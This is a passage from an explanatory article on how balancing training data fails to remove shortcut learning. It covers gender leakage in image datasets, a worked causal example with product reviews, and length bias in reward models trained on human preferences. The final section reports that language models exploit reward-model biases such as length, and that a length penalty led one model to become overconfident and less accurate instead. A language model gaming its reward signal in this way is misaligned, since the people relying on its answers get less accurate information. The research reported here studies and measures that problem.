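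- **Few examples.** They would give a large pretrained model a handful of examples instead of training it on a large dataset full of annotators' habits. They admit that pretraining may already have taught it shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, classifies the shortcuts that language models use when they learn from examples in a prompt, so this approach does not remove them either.

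### Attributes that leak through other features

Balancing even a single, fully recorded attribute can leave the shortcut in place if other features are linked to that attribute. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied gender in two sets of photographs of people: COCO, which has labels for objects such as plates, and imSitu, which has labels for activities such as cooking. They deleted photographs until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women.

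To measure what remained, they trained a second network to guess the person's gender, first from the correct labels and then from the outputs of a model trained to predict those labels. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. They define bias amplification as the accuracy of guesses from the model's outputs minus the accuracy of guesses from the correct labels with enough random errors added to match the model's accuracy. The last column shows F1, a measure of how well the model recognises objects or activities.

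| Dataset | Images | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model outputs | Amplification, points | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, all | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for guessing gender, but the models' outputs still revealed it, and amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and appear more often with women than with men, a model that links children to cooking will predict cooking more often for women. Balancing the data for the presence of children would require labelling them first. The hospital X-ray study raised the same concern, that a network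 may still use the hospital after disease rates match across hospitals.

The result is less stark than the unchanged amplification suggests. Balancing did remove some gender information on COCO, where guesses from the model's outputs became seven points less accurate. The guessing network also received detailed scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, which could account for part of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues measured leakage rather than worst-group accuracy, and a model can reveal gender without making more mistakes for either men or women.

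Adversarial training, which penalises a network if another network can guess gender from its internal features, worked better. On the full COCO data, it cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. Balancing had lowered F1 by almost 11 points without reducing amplification. Combining the two brought amplification down to 2.5 points, but F1 fell to 39.0.

Schrouff and colleagues found a similar remnant of the shortcut on CelebA. They trained a network from scratch on 4,096 group-balanced photographs and tested it on a balanced set. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4%, up from 31.4% with the original skewed data, but still far below the network's average of 83.9%. A classifier correctly predicted gender from the network's internal features 70.9% of the time, down from 86.8%. Some of the remaining accuracy gap may not come from the gender shortcut, because hair colour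 could be harder to judge in one group, and the test set had only 400 pictures.

### When balancing creates a dependence

Whether balancing works also depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. In Waterbirds, the species determines what the bird looks like, and the researchers chose the background separately. In other tasks, the input helps cause the label, as when the quality of a review affects whether readers vote it helpful. In such tasks, deleting examples by label can create a new correlation.

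Suppose good and poor reviews are equally common, and half of each are about popular products. Reviews of popular products contain a certain marker word, and readers are more generous to them. The arrows show causes:

$$\text{quality} \rightarrow \text{vote} \leftarrow \text{popularity} \rightarrow \text{marker}.$$

A good review gets a helpful vote 90% of the time with the marker and 50% without it. For a poor review, the rates are 50% and 10%. With 400 reviews, group balancing cuts each group to 60.

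| Group | Good / poor reviews before | Good / poor reviews after |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, helpful | 90 / 50 | 39 / 21 |
| Marker, not helpful | 10 / 50 | 10 / 50 |
| No marker, helpful | 50 / 10 | 50 / 10 |
| No marker, not helpful | 50 / 90 | 21 / 39 |

Before balancing, half of the reviews were good whether or not they had the marker. Afterwards, about 40% of those with the marker are good, compared with 60% of those without it. This happens because balancing gives more weight to reviews that got a helpful vote without having the marker. Popularity didn't help those reviews get the vote, so they were probably good.

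The shortcut also remains in a weaker form. The marker alone no longer predicts the vote, but among good reviews, 79% of those with the marker are helpful, compared with 70% of those without it. A model that can judge quality therefore still predicts the vote better if it also uses the marker.

Schrouff and colleagues give conditions under which this can't happen. Let $C$ be the core part of the input, $R$ the rest of it and $A$ the attribute. If the original data satisfy

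$$R \perp \{Y, C\} \mid A \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \perp A \mid Y,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of", then the best model for the balanced data uses only the core part, and its error stays the same however strongly the attribute and the label are correlated in the test data. The left-hand condition says that, once the attribute is known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label or the core part. The green cross violates it. The other condition says that examples with the same label have the same core features whatever their attribute. The reviews violate that one, since 64% of the helpful reviews with the marker are good but 83% of those without it. Waterbirds should satisfy both, because the backgrounds were pasted in. Real photographs may not, if gulls on land tend to stand and gulls on water tend to swim. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary,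 and a network with poor features can still fail when they hold.

A feature that mixes the label with the attribute also violates the conditions. Suppose the strip on the digit images is blue if the label is 1, the attribute is 1, or both. With four equal groups, two thirds of the images with a blue strip have label 1. The best rule based on the strip is right in three groups and wrong on every example with label 0 and attribute 1. When Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on balanced images with such a strip, its worst-group accuracy was 0%.

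They also tested this on Amazon reviews by adding an artificial marker to common words. Worst-group accuracy was 9% when they balanced only the classes and 40% when they balanced the groups, which is still worse than guessing. They describe the loss in accuracy as large, at 57.4% against 65.8%, but those figures come from test sets with different mixes. On the same test set, with no correlation, the group-balanced model did slightly better (58.3% against 55.8%).

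For tasks like this, they recommend a penalty that makes a model's predictions independent of the attribute, without balancing the data first. In the worked example, this penalty does no harm on the original reviews, because quality and the marker are unrelated. Balancing makes them related, so it would then penalize correct predictions of quality.

### Balancing response length in preference data

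Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human preferences. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People often prefer the longer answer, so reward models learn to favour length.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, balanced three preference datasets by length. If pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens longer than the rejected one outnumbered pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens shorter, they deleted the surplus at random. They did the same for every other difference in length. The correlations are between an answer's length and its reward, among answers to the same prompt.

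| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model accuracy, before → after | Correlation with length, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to general questions) | 55.7% | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack (answers to technical questions) | 59.6% | 70.0% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD (computer-generated dialogue) | 63.1% | 80.0% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

The correlation disappeared on two datasets and hardly changed on the third, while accuracy fell by seven to nine points on all three. On WebGPT, the balanced model did little better than guessing. Its drop in accuracy was larger than the 5.7 points by which always choosing the longer answer beats chance, so the deletions must have removed other useful information. On RLCD, the reward model may have relied on features that go with length, such as the amount of detail.

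The effect on the language model also varied by dataset. On Stack, training with the balanced reward model shortened the average answer from 257 to 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred the new answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the judges preferred the new answers only 44% of the time.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that length balancing can overcorrect. When they repeated it on WebGPT with a different model, the correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.11 and accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. They then used the lengths of the two answers in each test pair to separate pairs where length seemed to matter to people from pairs where it didn't. Errors fell from 64% to 37% where length didn't matter but rose from 19% to 44% where it did. The resulting language model wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before any preference training. GPT-4o, acting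 as judge, preferred this model's answers in 25% of cases and the unbalanced version's in 45%, though such judges may themselves favour long answers.

Length is partly a core feature, because some questions need a long answer. Bu and colleagues' own method learns from each prompt how much length should count. It removed nearly all of the overall correlation and raised accuracy slightly, to 63.2%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also treats length bias as more than a spurious correlation, and tests for it by comparing the rewards for a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer to the same maths question. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) adds an explicit length penalty to balanced sampling. Instead of balancing, Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate new pairs of answers that separate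 quality from wordiness.

Even when the correlation with length disappears, another shortcut may replace it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The experiment used a penalty rather than balanced data, but balancing also targets one feature and doesn't address others correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the trained language model's answers, because testing the reward model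 on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish the two outcomes.
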